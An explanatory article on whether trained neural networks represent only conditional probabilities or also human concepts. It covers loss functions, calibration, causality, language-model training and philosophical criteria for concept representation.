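# Whether neural networks represent only conditional probabilities or also concepts

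## The question and the three answers to it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers give it examples and gradually adjust those numbers until it can accurately predict, for example, which animal a photograph shows or which word comes next in a sentence. Computer scientists and philosophers of science disagree about what the finished network represents. Some hold that it contains concepts, such as *wheel* or *cat*, which researchers can find. Others hold that it contains only estimates of how likely each answer is, and that people who find concepts in it are reading them into it.

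Suppose a network that classifies photographs labels one "cat", and researchers find a single component inside it that becomes active when a picture shows a cat's face. Does the network have the concept of a cat, or does it only have a good estimate of how probable the label "cat" is given the pixels, and a component that helps compute that estimate? *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes such a component in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The paper reports that the component also responds to the fronts of cars and to cat legs, so even calling it a "cat-face detector" involves some interpretation.

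### Units, weights and probabilities

Researchers call these components units, or neurons, and arrange them in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, often one that leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation. The first layer receives the input (for an image, its pixel values) and the last layer gives the prediction.

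The conditional probability P(Y|X) is how likely each value of the target Y is, given the input X. For example, suppose a small classifier receives two numbers, *e* and *w*, for each photograph and Y is whether the photograph shows a cat. The number *e* is 1 if the photograph shows pointed ears and 0 if it does not, and *w* is defined the same way for whiskers. If 200 photographs in a collection show both features, and 180 of them show cats, the conditional probability of a cat given pointed ears and whiskers is 180/200, or 0.9. Suppose it is 0.1 for every other combination of ears and whiskers.

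Network A, which has one unit between input and output, can reproduce these figures. Its unit has the activation *h* = max(0, *e* + *w* − 1), which is 1 for pictures that show both ears and whiskers and 0 for the rest. The output is 0.1 + 0.8*h*, so it is 0.9 for pictures with both features and 0.1 otherwise.

Training can find such weights, usually starting from random ones. A learning algorithm runs labelled examples through the network and scores each prediction with a loss function, which measures how bad the error is. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Suppose the loss is the squared difference between the output and the truth (1 for a cat, 0 for anything else), and 90% of pictures with ears and whiskers show cats. For these pictures, an output of 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.25, while an output of 0.9 gives 0.09,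 the lowest possible. So training pushes the output towards the conditional probability.

But the loss depends only on the output, and a network with different internals can give the same output. Network B has two units, *u* = max(0, *e*) and *v* = max(0, *e* − *w*), and its output is 0.1 + 0.8*u* − 0.8*v*.

| The picture shows | Unit *h* (network A) | Unit *u* (network B) | Unit *v* (network B) | Output of A and of B |
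|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| pointed ears only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| whiskers only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| ears and whiskers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Network A has a unit that is active only for cat-like faces. Network B has no such unit. Its unit *u* is active for any pointed ears, including a fox's, and its unit *v* is active for pointed ears without whiskers. Finding "cat face" in network B therefore requires reading both units and checking that *u* is on and *v* is off. The two networks make identical predictions and have identical losses. This example is simpler than a real classifier because the networks receive ears and whiskers as inputs, while a real classifier receives pixels and has to compute anything like an ear from them.

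### The story that networks must share our concepts

Timo Freiesleben, a philosopher of science at the University of Tübingen, has done more than most to press the question of what is really in there. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets out a story that he thinks large parts of the machine-learning community believe. It has four steps:

1. Networks can do things that only people could do in the past, such as classifying videos or producing human-like text.
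2. People rely on concepts when they do these things. They see an image as made up of objects, and they take a text to follow grammatical rules.
3. To do the same tasks, networks must have developed the same concepts.
4. These concepts sit in identifiable parts of the network. Whether the part is a weight, a unit or a whole layer depends on the type of network, and on whom one asks.

He uses "human concept" to mean any concept that at least one person uses and can communicate about. He acknowledges the findings that made the story attractive, including early layers that closely resemble the edge detectors human engineers design, a unit in a text classifier that tracks whether a passage is positive or negative in tone, and units in language models with a connection to space and time. If the story were true, it would explain why networks work so well. It would also suggest that human concepts,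 perhaps including scientific kinds such as the chemical elements, arise naturally from solving hard prediction problems.

The argument depends mainly on the third step, and on the word "must". A network's ability to do a task that people do with concepts shows that it has the same concepts only if there is no other way to do the task. Networks A and B get the same answers in two different ways, and a network that works from pixels could use far more. The fourth step needs separate support, because a network could have a concept without storing it in any one place. There are therefore three positions, each with defenders: accepting the whole argument, rejecting the inference to shared concepts, and accepting that networks have concepts but denying that these are located in identifiable parts.

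### Three answers

**Concepts in single units.** On this view, the cat-face unit represents the concept of a cat face. Olah and colleagues claim that the basic elements of a network are features, and that features correspond to "directions", meaning weighted combinations of the units in a layer. They say that a feature's direction is often a single unit. After studying individual units for what they describe as thousands of hours, they concluded that people can understand the typical unit or, in some cases, some other direction. Bau, Zhou and colleagues had earlier tried to measure this in *Network Dissection* (2017). They scored every unit in several image networks by how well the places where it was most active overlapped with regions that people had labelled with a word. Their examples include a unit for table lamps in a network trained to recognise places and a unit for bicycle wheels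 in one trained to recognise objects. Both groups are more cautious than their critics tend to acknowledge. Olah and colleagues call their claims speculative and discuss units with several unrelated meanings. Bau and colleagues write that concepts "sometimes" emerge in individual units and say they expect the inner layers to be partly non-local. Freiesleben criticises the belief that networks store all concepts individually in single units, which goes somewhat further than what either group claimed.

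**Only conditional probabilities.** Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* that the weights of a neural network have no counterparts in the world. In Newton's account of the Earth and the Moon, by contrast, each symbol stands for something, such as a mass or the strength of gravity. They hold that only the trained network as a whole represents something, namely some aspect of the conditional distribution P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and target in the data. On this view, a researcher who finds a cat-face unit has found an association between a unit and a concept, not the concept itself.

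**Concepts stored holistically.** A network may have learned the concept of a cat without storing it in any single unit. In Network B, for example, "cat face" is spread over two units, each of which also does something else. Freiesleben lists holistic storage as separate from the other two options, and he reports that the machine-learning researchers Leavitt and Morcos recommend treating networks as distributed representations, in which many units together code any one thing. "Holistic" can mean stored in a handful of units, in a pattern across one layer, or in the entire network, and the directions that Olah and colleagues describe would count as holistic storage in the loosest of these senses. Not everyone who stresses distribution speaks of concepts. The philosopher Phillip Hintikka Kieval, as Freiesleben summarises him, accepts that networks learn useful higher-order representations but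 opposes representationalist accounts of networks altogether.

### Where "only conditional probabilities" comes from

The blunt version of the probability answer has a complicated publication history. Freiesleben and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 11 June 2022 and the last on 15 July 2024. Freiesleben also included it as the first of five papers in his Munich dissertation, *What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (2022). The journal *Minds and Machines* published the revised text as *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, König and colleagues, 2024). Freiesleben's solo chapter, which contains the four-step story, went online as a preprint in December 2023, and he revised it in March 2024. Durán and Pozzi (2026) print it as chapter 13 of *Philosophy of Science for Machine Learning*.

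The phrase that networks "only represent conditional probabilities" comes from the chapter, where Freiesleben uses it to sum up the 2022 paper. The paper itself uses "only" differently. Freiesleben and colleagues say that a model represents aspects of the world *only as a whole*, and that what it represents as a whole derives from P(Y|X). They mainly reject the idea that one can learn about the world by interpreting a network's parts. This claim is narrower than the summary suggests, and in a footnote they allow an exception for some networks that generate images, in which researchers have linked changes to individual elements with changes to the concepts in the picture.

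In 2022 Freiesleben and three colleagues called the analysis of single elements "a hopeless enterprise" without qualification. In the 2024 revision they write that it "appears to be" one, "at least if the goal is to support scientific inference". But the revision is more sceptical in another respect. They had first asked only in what sense individual elements represent, and they now ask whether those elements represent at all. Both versions concentrate on supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, and on data drawn independently from one unchanging source.

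Freiesleben's own view in the chapter is milder than his summary of the paper, which he accepts only with large exceptions, if at all. In his section headings, he writes that networks *do* learn conditional probabilities, *might* learn human concepts, and *probably don't* represent human concepts in units. He thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people do not use. He also expects networks that generate data to represent concepts better than networks that only classify, since generating seems to him to require a richer set of concepts.

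### A weak and a strong reading

Two claims hide in the phrase, and much of the disagreement depends on which of them someone has in mind.

On the weak reading, training guarantees only that a network learns conditional probabilities. The loss scores predictions, so a network can lower it only by predicting better. Anything else that forms inside the network is a by-product, which researchers have to establish case by case. Even "guarantees" is slightly too strong, because, as Freiesleben points out, the standard theorems of statistical learning theory do not prove that networks get close to the best possible predictor. He bases his confidence that they do on their practical success.

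On the strong reading, a neural network represents only conditional probabilities, meaning how likely each label is for a given input. If a unit is active for cat faces, its activity is part of how the network computes these probabilities, and the concept of a cat face exists only in the mind of the person looking at the unit.

The weak reading does not imply the strong one. Networks A and B have the same loss, but only network A has the unit *h*, so the loss does not guarantee such a unit, and the weak reading is true of both networks. Anyone who holds the strong reading of network A has to explain why *h* does not represent a cat's face, even though it is active for exactly the pictures with cat-like faces and raises the probability of "cat" when it is active. There may be a good reason, but it would have to come from an account of what representing a concept requires, because the mathematics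 of the loss does not supply one.

If the strong reading is right, people who search networks for concepts can stop, because there are none to find. If only the weak reading is right, the search makes sense, but they cannot infer from a network's good predictions that it represents a given concept, let alone that a single unit does.

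## Why training makes a network approximate conditional probabilities

The weak reading rests on a result from statistics. For each of the usual loss functions, the predictions with the lowest expected loss are the conditional distribution P(Y|X) or something that can be computed from it, such as its average. Training reduces the loss, so a network that trains well should end up close to these predictions.

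### The best prediction under four losses

Let *m* be any function that turns an input *x* into a prediction *m*(*x*), and let L(*y*, *m*(*x*)) be the loss when the true value is *y*. The expected prediction error of *m* is its average loss over all the cases that could come up, not just the ones in the training data. For a single input *x* it is

EPE(*x*) = Σ P(*y*|*x*) · L(*y*, *m*(*x*)), summed over all possible values *y*.

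The sum weights the loss for each possible answer by that answer's probability. (For a continuous target, an integral replaces the sum.) The optimal predictor is the function with the lowest expected prediction error. If *m* can be any function, its value at one input doesn't restrict its value at another, so one can find the optimal predictor by choosing, for each input separately, the prediction that makes the sum smallest.

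Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate their argument with a network that predicts students' maths grades on a scale from 0 to 20. Suppose the network receives identical inputs for five students whose grades are 6, 6, 9, 13 and 16. It has to make the same prediction for all five, and the best prediction depends on the loss function.

| Prediction for all five | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Share of wrong predictions (0-1 loss) |
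|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (the mean) | **15.6** | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| 9 (the median) | 16.6 | **3.4** | 0.8 |
| 6 (the most frequent grade) | 31.6 | 4.0 | **0.6** |

The mean minimizes the average squared error. For any guess *c*, that error equals the variance of the grades plus the squared distance between *c* and the mean. The variance is 15.6 here whatever the network predicts. Guessing 9 adds 1² to that, and guessing 6 adds 4².

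With absolute error, the best guess is the median. Raising the guess slightly brings it closer to every student above it and takes it further from every student below it, so this reduces the total error as long as more students are above the guess than below it.

The 0-1 loss treats the grades as categories, counting every wrong guess as 1 and every right guess as 0. The expected loss is then 1 minus the probability of the guessed grade, so the guess that minimizes it is the most probable grade, 6, even though 6 is not a typical grade for this group.

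All three predictions discard information. An output of 10, for example, would be just as good if all five students had scored exactly 10. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, the network instead predicts a whole distribution. It gives a probability to every possible answer, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one.

Suppose 70% of the photographs that look like *x* show cats, and the network assigns probability *q* to "cat". The loss is −ln *q* when the photograph shows a cat and −ln(1 − *q*) otherwise, so the expected loss is −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

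| Predicted probability of "cat" | Loss if it is a cat | Loss if it is not | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 1.204 | **0.611** |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |

A prediction of 0.9 does better than 0.7 on the cats, but it does so much worse on the other 30% that its expected loss is higher. The derivative of the expected loss for a prediction *q*, −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), is zero only at *q* = 0.7, where the loss is lowest. The same calculation works for any other true probability.

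For any number of possible answers, the expected cross-entropy is the sum of two terms. The first is the entropy of the true distribution, which measures how unpredictable the answer is and which no network can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. In the cat example, the entropy is 0.611, and the divergence is 0.082 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.154 for a prediction of 0.9.

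The phrase "conditional probabilities" is exactly right for networks trained with cross-entropy. It also fits networks trained with squared error on a target that is either 0 or 1, since the mean of zeros and ones is the share of ones. This is why the squared loss was lowest at an output of 0.9 in networks A and B. The phrase is loose for a network that predicts grades or temperatures, because the network can minimize its loss by outputting one summary of the distribution, whatever the rest looks like.

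### What the result leaves open

The derivation shows which outputs minimize expected loss, but not that any particular network learns to produce them. For some inputs, it doesn't even determine what the output should be.

Freiesleben points out that the optimal predictor is uniquely determined only for inputs that can occur. Suppose no photograph in the collection shows whiskers without pointed ears. A third network, with the output 0.1 + 0.8*w*, then has the same loss as networks A and B, although it ignores ears. It would assign a 90% probability of being a cat to a picture with whiskers and no pointed ears, while A and B would assign 10%. Some attacks on image classifiers exploit this by using inputs unlike anything in the data.

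Data are also finite. Training minimises the average loss over the training examples, and almost every photograph occurs there once, with one label. The share of cats among training pictures identical to a given cat picture is therefore 100%, and the training loss is lowest when the network gives probability 1 to the label of every training picture. Networks can reach this point, and Freiesleben notes that they can fit even random noise perfectly. Whether a network instead gives 0.7 to new pictures that look like *x* depends on how it treats similar pictures, and so on its architecture, starting weights and learning algorithm as well as the loss.

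Researchers estimate a network's expected error on examples held back from training, but they cannot tell from this estimate alone how far the network is from the optimum. In predicting the grades of held-back students, the network of Freiesleben and colleagues had an average squared error of 8.9, against 12.4 for a linear model. Some of the 8.9 comes from variation in grades that no predictor could explain from these inputs, and the rest comes from the network falling short of the optimum.

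Optimisation can also fail. Gradient descent, the standard learning algorithm, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, so it could get stuck in a local minimum, where no small step reduces the loss further even though a better setting exists elsewhere. Freiesleben reports a proposal by the machine-learning theorist Mikhail Belkin that when a network has many more weights than training examples, every setting of the weights is close to one that fits the data perfectly, so every local minimum is as good as the best one. That would explain why training so often reaches a very low training loss, but not why the resulting network also does well on new data.

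The standard theorems of statistical learning theory do not close this gap, because they bound the difference between training error and expected error only for families of functions with limited flexibility. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. It is infinite for neural networks of unrestricted size, and for a network of fixed size it is finite but usually so large compared with the amount of data that the theorems allow almost any error.

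### Calibration

Calibration is a weaker property than closeness to P(Y|X) and is easier to establish. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that the answers to which it gives 70% are right 70% of the time. A calibrated predictor can still be useless. If half the pictures in a collection show cats, a network that outputs 0.5 for every picture is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which pictures show cats.

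There is good reason to expect training with cross-entropy to produce calibration, even if it doesn't find the best network. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a short version of the argument. Suppose we take all the outputs to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply their probabilities by a factor *s*, and rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. At *s* = 1, the slope of the loss equals in size the difference between the total probability the model gives these outputs and their actual share of the data. If the two differ, a small change to *s* in the right direction lowers the loss, so the model is not at a local minimum. The argument requires only that training reaches a local minimum and that the model is flexible enough to do this rescaling.

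Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove more generally that a model has perfectly calibrated confidence if and only if no remapping of its confidence levels would lower its loss. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where it is 70% confident, it could lower its loss by being a little less confident on all of them. The researchers then assume that training makes such easy improvements. They have only partial proofs of this, but it is modest compared with assuming that the network is optimal.

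Measurements on language models before fine-tuning fit the argument well. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tried to improve the predictions of 45 public models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on web text collected in August 2026. Their corrections could use only the predicted probabilities and not the text, so any improvement had to come from fixing miscalibration. A correction with two adjustable numbers never lowered the loss by more than 0.05%, and much more flexible corrections lowered it by less than 0.34%. For the Pythia and Qwen models, the average gap between the probability of the top prediction and its actual success rate was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points. They warn that small gains from recalibration do not rule out errors their corrections could not detect.

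The same work shows that a calibrated model can still differ considerably from the true conditional probabilities. The part of the loss that a perfect predictor would remove shrinks slowly as models grow. For one family, DataDecide, it falls roughly as the inverse fourth root of the number of parameters, so halving it takes a model about sixteen times as large. This result depends on an estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also compared models that differ only in the random seed of their training. These models give different probabilities for the same input, and in the Pythia family a tenfold increase in size reduces the difference by only about a quarter. Two such models cannot both be equal to P(Y|X), so it is accurate to say that these networks approximate conditional probabilities, but not that they match them exactly.

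### Seeing and intervening

Even a perfect estimate of P(Y|X) describes how X and Y are associated in the data. It does not determine what would happen to Y if somebody changed X. In Freiesleben's example, a lender's data show that people with more pets are more likely to repay their loans, but this does not mean that getting more pets would make an applicant more creditworthy.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose half of all applicants have a high income. Of these, 80% own a pet and 95% repay. Of the applicants with a low income, 20% own a pet and 65% repay. Within each income group, pet owners and non-owners repay at the same rate.

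- **Seeing a pet.** Among pet owners, 80% have a high income, so the share who repay is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.89. Among people without pets it is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.71.
- **Giving everyone a pet.** Incomes stay as they were, half high and half low, so the share who repay is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.80. It is also 0.80 if the lender takes every pet away.

The intervention is usually written P(Y|do(X)), while the ordinary conditional probability is written P(Y|X). *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) gives the rule for calculating P(Y|do(X)), which is to write the joint distribution as a product with one term for each variable given its causes, then drop the term for the variable one sets by hand. In the example, that term is the probability of owning a pet given one's income.

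A network that receives only the number of pets and minimises cross-entropy will output 0.89 for pet owners, which is the correct conditional probability. The data on pets and repayment would look the same if pets made their owners more responsible and thereby raised repayment from 71% to 89%. In that world, giving everyone a pet would produce 89% repayment, but the trained network would be the same. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) makes the general point that the effect of an intervention is encoded in the causal model that generates a distribution, not in the distribution.

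Adding income to the inputs would remove this problem, because pets carry no extra information about repayment once income is known, but it would not make the network causal. Suppose the inputs also include the number of payment reminders a customer has received. Missed payments cause reminders, so reminders predict default very well, but a bank that stopped sending them would not improve anyone's finances. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) shows that the optimal predictor uses both the causes and the effects of the target, because it multiplies the probability of the target given its causes by the probability of each effect given the target.

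Freiesleben and colleagues place supervised models on the lowest rung of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which is association. The higher rungs are intervention and what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can use supervised models to estimate causal effects only with further assumptions, for example that they have measured every common cause of the input and the target.

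Freiesleben goes further in his own chapter and writes that current networks neither learn nor represent the causal mechanism between X and Y. The mathematics supports a weaker claim, that a network doesn't need to capture the mechanism, because one that relies on reminders can do just as well or better.

### Predicting the next token

Language models fit the same scheme. The input X is a stretch of text, called the context, and the target Y is the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. During pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy of the model's next-token predictions over huge amounts of text. The optimal predictor is P(next token | context), the probability of each possible next token in text like the training data. Researchers call the pretrained model a base model.

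Estimating the probability of every next token is the same task as estimating the distribution of whole texts, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Critics sometimes conclude from next-token prediction that a base model is a mere autocomplete that has learned only which words follow which. Kalai and colleagues reply that, because of this equivalence, the description has little statistical significance.

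The distribution describes text, so a model can estimate it well and still produce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues show this for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no learnable pattern. They expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthday facts in its training data appear exactly once, because a calibrated model with too little information spreads its probability over plausible dates. Always answering "I don't know" would avoid these errors but fit the text poorly.

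The probabilities can also be accurate for the meanings of whole answers, which the loss never scores directly. Nakkiran and colleagues asked models questions such as the capital of France, drew 50 answers to each question, and grouped the answers that meant the same thing ("Paris", "It's Paris"). They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence in that meaning. Across more than 650 experiments, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this confidence was nearly always well calibrated when base models answered straight away. It was not well calibrated when the same models reasoned step by step through maths problems before answering.

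They propose that a model can adjust its confidence in an answer only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it is likely to give. To test this, they trained a small add-on to base models to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from the question alone. Models for which this was easy were also better calibrated. The result matters to the debate about concepts because "answers that mean Paris" is a category of meaning, while the training data contain only tokens. But confidence in a category is still a conditional probability, the sum of the probabilities of all the strings in the category, so the finding does not by itself decide between the weak and the strong reading.

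### After reinforcement learning

Very few people talk to a base model. Developers usually continue with post-training, which often begins with more next-token prediction on examples of good answers. This still fits a conditional distribution, but now that of the chosen answers. Reinforcement learning, which often follows, has a different objective. The model writes an answer, a person, a program or another model scores it, and the algorithm changes the weights to make answers with high scores, called rewards, more probable.

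Suppose the evidence available to a model gives answer A a 0.7 probability of being right and answer B a 0.3 probability. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that answers A with probability *q* and B otherwise has an expected reward of 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), or 0.3 + 0.4*q*. This is highest when *q* is 1, so the best policy is to answer A every time. A model that does so has a next-token probability near 1 for an answer that is wrong 30% of the time.

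*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes how developers usually start reinforcement learning from the base model and constrain the trained model to stay near the base model's distribution. A common constraint subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model. The best policy's probability for each answer is then the base model's probability times an exponential function of the answer's expected reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With a penalty constant of 0.2, the probability of answer A in the example rises from 0.70 to about 0.95, which is between its frequency in the data and the probability that maximizing reward alone would give.

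Measurements show this overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and clearly less so afterward. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six newer base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Calibration error here is the average gap between a model's confidence in an option and how often options given that confidence are right.

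| Model | Accuracy, base → post-trained (%) | Calibration error, base → post-trained (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 → 69.1 | 6.6 → 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 → 79.3 | 5.7 → 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 → 73.0 | 4.3 → 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 → 83.2 | 4.0 → 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 → 58.1 | 6.2 → 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 → 74.5 | 10.3 → 24.5 |

Every model became more accurate but less well calibrated after post-training. Most of the loss of calibration remained when the post-trained models received the questions without the chat format, exactly as the base models had. Post-training combines several steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

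A smaller comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues comes closer to doing so. They tested three versions of one model, Mistral 7B: the base model, a version with further next-token training on example answers, and a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Only the last was badly calibrated. The comparison covers one model family, and preference optimisation is related to reinforcement learning but not identical to it. Still, the result is what one would expect if the change of objective causes the poor calibration.

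Whether reinforcement learning ruins a model's probabilities depends on the reward. Kalai and colleagues blame grading schemes that give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", since guessing then never scores worse than abstaining. They propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, so that answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than *t* confident. *CALIBER* (2026) instead rewards models for stating a confidence that has a small squared error. By the argument about squared error above, the best confidence to state is the actual chance of being right. The target is again a probability, but it is the probability that the model's own answer is correct, which is not a frequency in any text.

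A post-trained model still outputs a probability for every possible next token given the context, so it still computes conditional probabilities. In a base model, a probability of 0.7 is an estimate of how often a token follows such a context in the training text. After reinforcement learning, however, it is the chance that the model will produce that token, which the algorithm has adjusted according to what earned a reward. The claim that a network represents only the conditional probabilities of its data therefore does not describe a finished chatbot. Freiesleben and colleagues limited their argument to supervised learning, so they did not claim that it does.

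The pretraining data still influence the model after reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* finds that the base model's distribution strongly affects what reinforcement learning achieves. It tests this by raising or lowering the probability of a target answer in the base model before reinforcement learning begins. Earlier studies it cites found that rewards mostly shift probability towards things the base model could already do. A model trained this way is partly an estimate of human text and partly a policy for earning rewards.

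## What it takes for a network to represent a concept

Whether unit *h* in network A represents a cat's face or only helps to compute a number depends on what it takes to represent a concept. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several accounts, and a unit can satisfy one but not another.

### What concepts do

Freiesleben starts from two roles that he considers essential to concepts and leaves aside the old dispute about what concepts are. In their abstractional role, concepts sort things into instances and non-instances. The London and Munich metros are both instances of *metro*, and a person who has learned the concept can decide fairly reliably whether it applies to another railway. In their functional role, concepts enable people to do things. A child who has learned *addition* can solve moderately difficult sums that she has never seen. Learning comes in degrees, so she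 may manage positive numbers but fail with negative ones.

One can define a concept by its extension, the collection of things it applies to, or by its intension, the set of properties a thing must have for the concept to apply. The extension of *metro* is every metro on Earth. Having a stem, roots and wood is part of the intension of *tree*. Two concepts can have nearly the same extension but different meanings, as "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" do. The difference between extension and meaning matters for networks because labelled training examples are a sample of a concept's extension, while the people who wrote the labels relied on its meaning.

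A concept counts as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, so the set of human concepts changes over time. *Smartphone* became one recently, and people 100,000 years ago probably had rich hunting concepts that nobody understands today. A network can therefore come to represent a human concept without changing. If a unit responds to a fabric texture that nobody has noticed, it starts to represent a human concept when a researcher notices the texture and explains it to a colleague.

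### Coactivation and functional role

Freiesleben proposes that a part U of a model represents a learned concept C if it meets two conditions:

- **Coactivation.** U becomes active when the input is an instance of C.
- **Functional role.** Removing or manipulating U takes away or changes what C does in the model's predictions.

U can be a variable, a parameter, a mathematical relation or a combination of these. In Newton's law of gravity, the variable *m* represents mass because the law predicts a stronger pull on other bodies when *m* is larger. Part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network cannot add without it.

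Unit *h* in network A meets both conditions for "cat face" because it is active for exactly the cat-like faces and switching it off leaves an output of 0.1 for every picture. In network B, the difference *u* − *v* takes the same values as *h*, and switching off both units also leaves an output of 0.1 for every picture. The definition allows U to be a combination of units, so network B also represents a cat face. The definition therefore covers both concepts in single units and concepts spread over several.

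### Three hard cases

Freiesleben mentions a classifier that may learn to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Suppose 90 of 100 wolf photographs show snow, but only 10 of 100 husky photographs do. A unit that detects snow then coactivates with *wolf* fairly well, and without it the network can no longer recognise wolves. The unit therefore seems to meet both conditions for representing *wolf*, even though it detects snow.

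The mistake becomes clear with photographs of wolves on grass and huskies on snow, because the unit is inactive for those wolves and active for those huskies. Coactivation therefore has to hold on inputs where the concept and the features that usually accompany it occur separately, not just in the data at hand. Freiesleben's definition does not specify the range of inputs over which coactivation must hold, so whoever applies it has to choose one.

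Whether the same unit plays the functional role of *snow* depends on what that role is. If it is whatever snow does in this network's predictions, the unit plays it, since removing the unit removes the effect of snow on the label. If it is what people can do with the concept, such as expecting cold ground and visible tracks, the unit plays almost none of it. Freiesleben's wording, which ties the role to "the prediction", favours the first, narrower reading. On that reading, a network can represent a good human concept even if it uses the concept badly.

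Suppose we add a unit to network A that copies the whisker input *w*, and give its connection to the output a weight of zero. The unit's activation shows whether a picture has whiskers, but the output never depends on the unit. It therefore meets the coactivation condition but not the functional one.

Whether the idle unit represents whiskers depends on what "represents" means. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes representation as information, as usable information and as information in use. In the first and loosest sense, any internal state that depends statistically on something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Usable information must also bear on the system's goals or have a format that other parts of the system could read. The retina's output, for example, contains information about which object a person is looking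 at, but that information becomes readable only after much further processing. The idle unit is informative and easy to read, but the network does not use it, so it represents whiskers only in the first two senses.

Baker and colleagues do not think the strictest usage is always the right one, since different research projects need different notions. But when the question is whether a network's predictions rely on concepts, the representations have to be ones the network uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes how earlier researchers were tempted to overlook this, showing that they could recover some information from a network's activity but not that the network used it in its computations.

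The idle unit differs from a concept that a person has but never uses. Someone may know what an okapi is and never mention one. She would still use the concept if anyone asked her about okapis, whereas no input would make the idle unit affect the output. The verdict could change if retraining the network for another task gave the unit's connection a nonzero weight.

Suppose *h* in network A is replaced with two identical copies, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the next layer computes *s* = min(1, *h*₁ + *h*₂) and outputs 0.1 + 0.8*s*. For a cat face, the copies add up to 2, so *s* is 1 and the output is 0.9. Switching off one copy lowers the sum to 1, which leaves *s* and the output unchanged. The output falls to 0.1 only if both are switched off. Judged by removing one unit at a time, neither copy plays any functional role, although together they carry the concept.

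One solution is to take the pair as U, as the definition allows. The researcher then has to test combinations of units and look for the smallest one that works, because any larger group that includes the pair also passes the removal test. The other solution is to manipulate a unit instead of removing it, which the definition allows with the words "or manipulating". If the researcher forces *h*₁ to 1 for a picture without a cat, *s* becomes 1 and the output jumps from 0.1 to 0.9. Switching a unit on can therefore reveal a role that doesn't show when the unit is switched off. Because real networks have redundancy, anyone who only removes units one at a time will miss concepts.

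### Concepts as parts of a web

Some philosophers think that sorting and use are not enough for a network to represent a concept. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, also treats concepts as abilities and does not require consciousness, but he thinks a network must capture some of a concept's meaning as well as its extension. He takes meaning to include inferential relations, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs, a head and fur. He sees signs of such relations in a network that classifies places. It develops something like *airplane* and uses it to classify both airfields and hangars, although no label mentioned airplanes.

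Räz also explains why it is hard to tell which concept a network has acquired. People identify the concept from a set of instances, and the same region of a picture can fit several descriptions. Where a person sees a plane, the network may have detected a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Relations to other concepts could help to tell these apart. For example, a unit for airplanes should respond to a biplane with no shiny tube, and a tube detector should respond to a striped pipe in a factory.

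*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) takes a position between "concepts" and "mere statistics". Boge calls part of a network a functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the same causal roles in those tasks as a concept would, but fails to do so in some other task. The proxy supports the inferences the concept would support in those tasks, but it lacks the concept's meaning.

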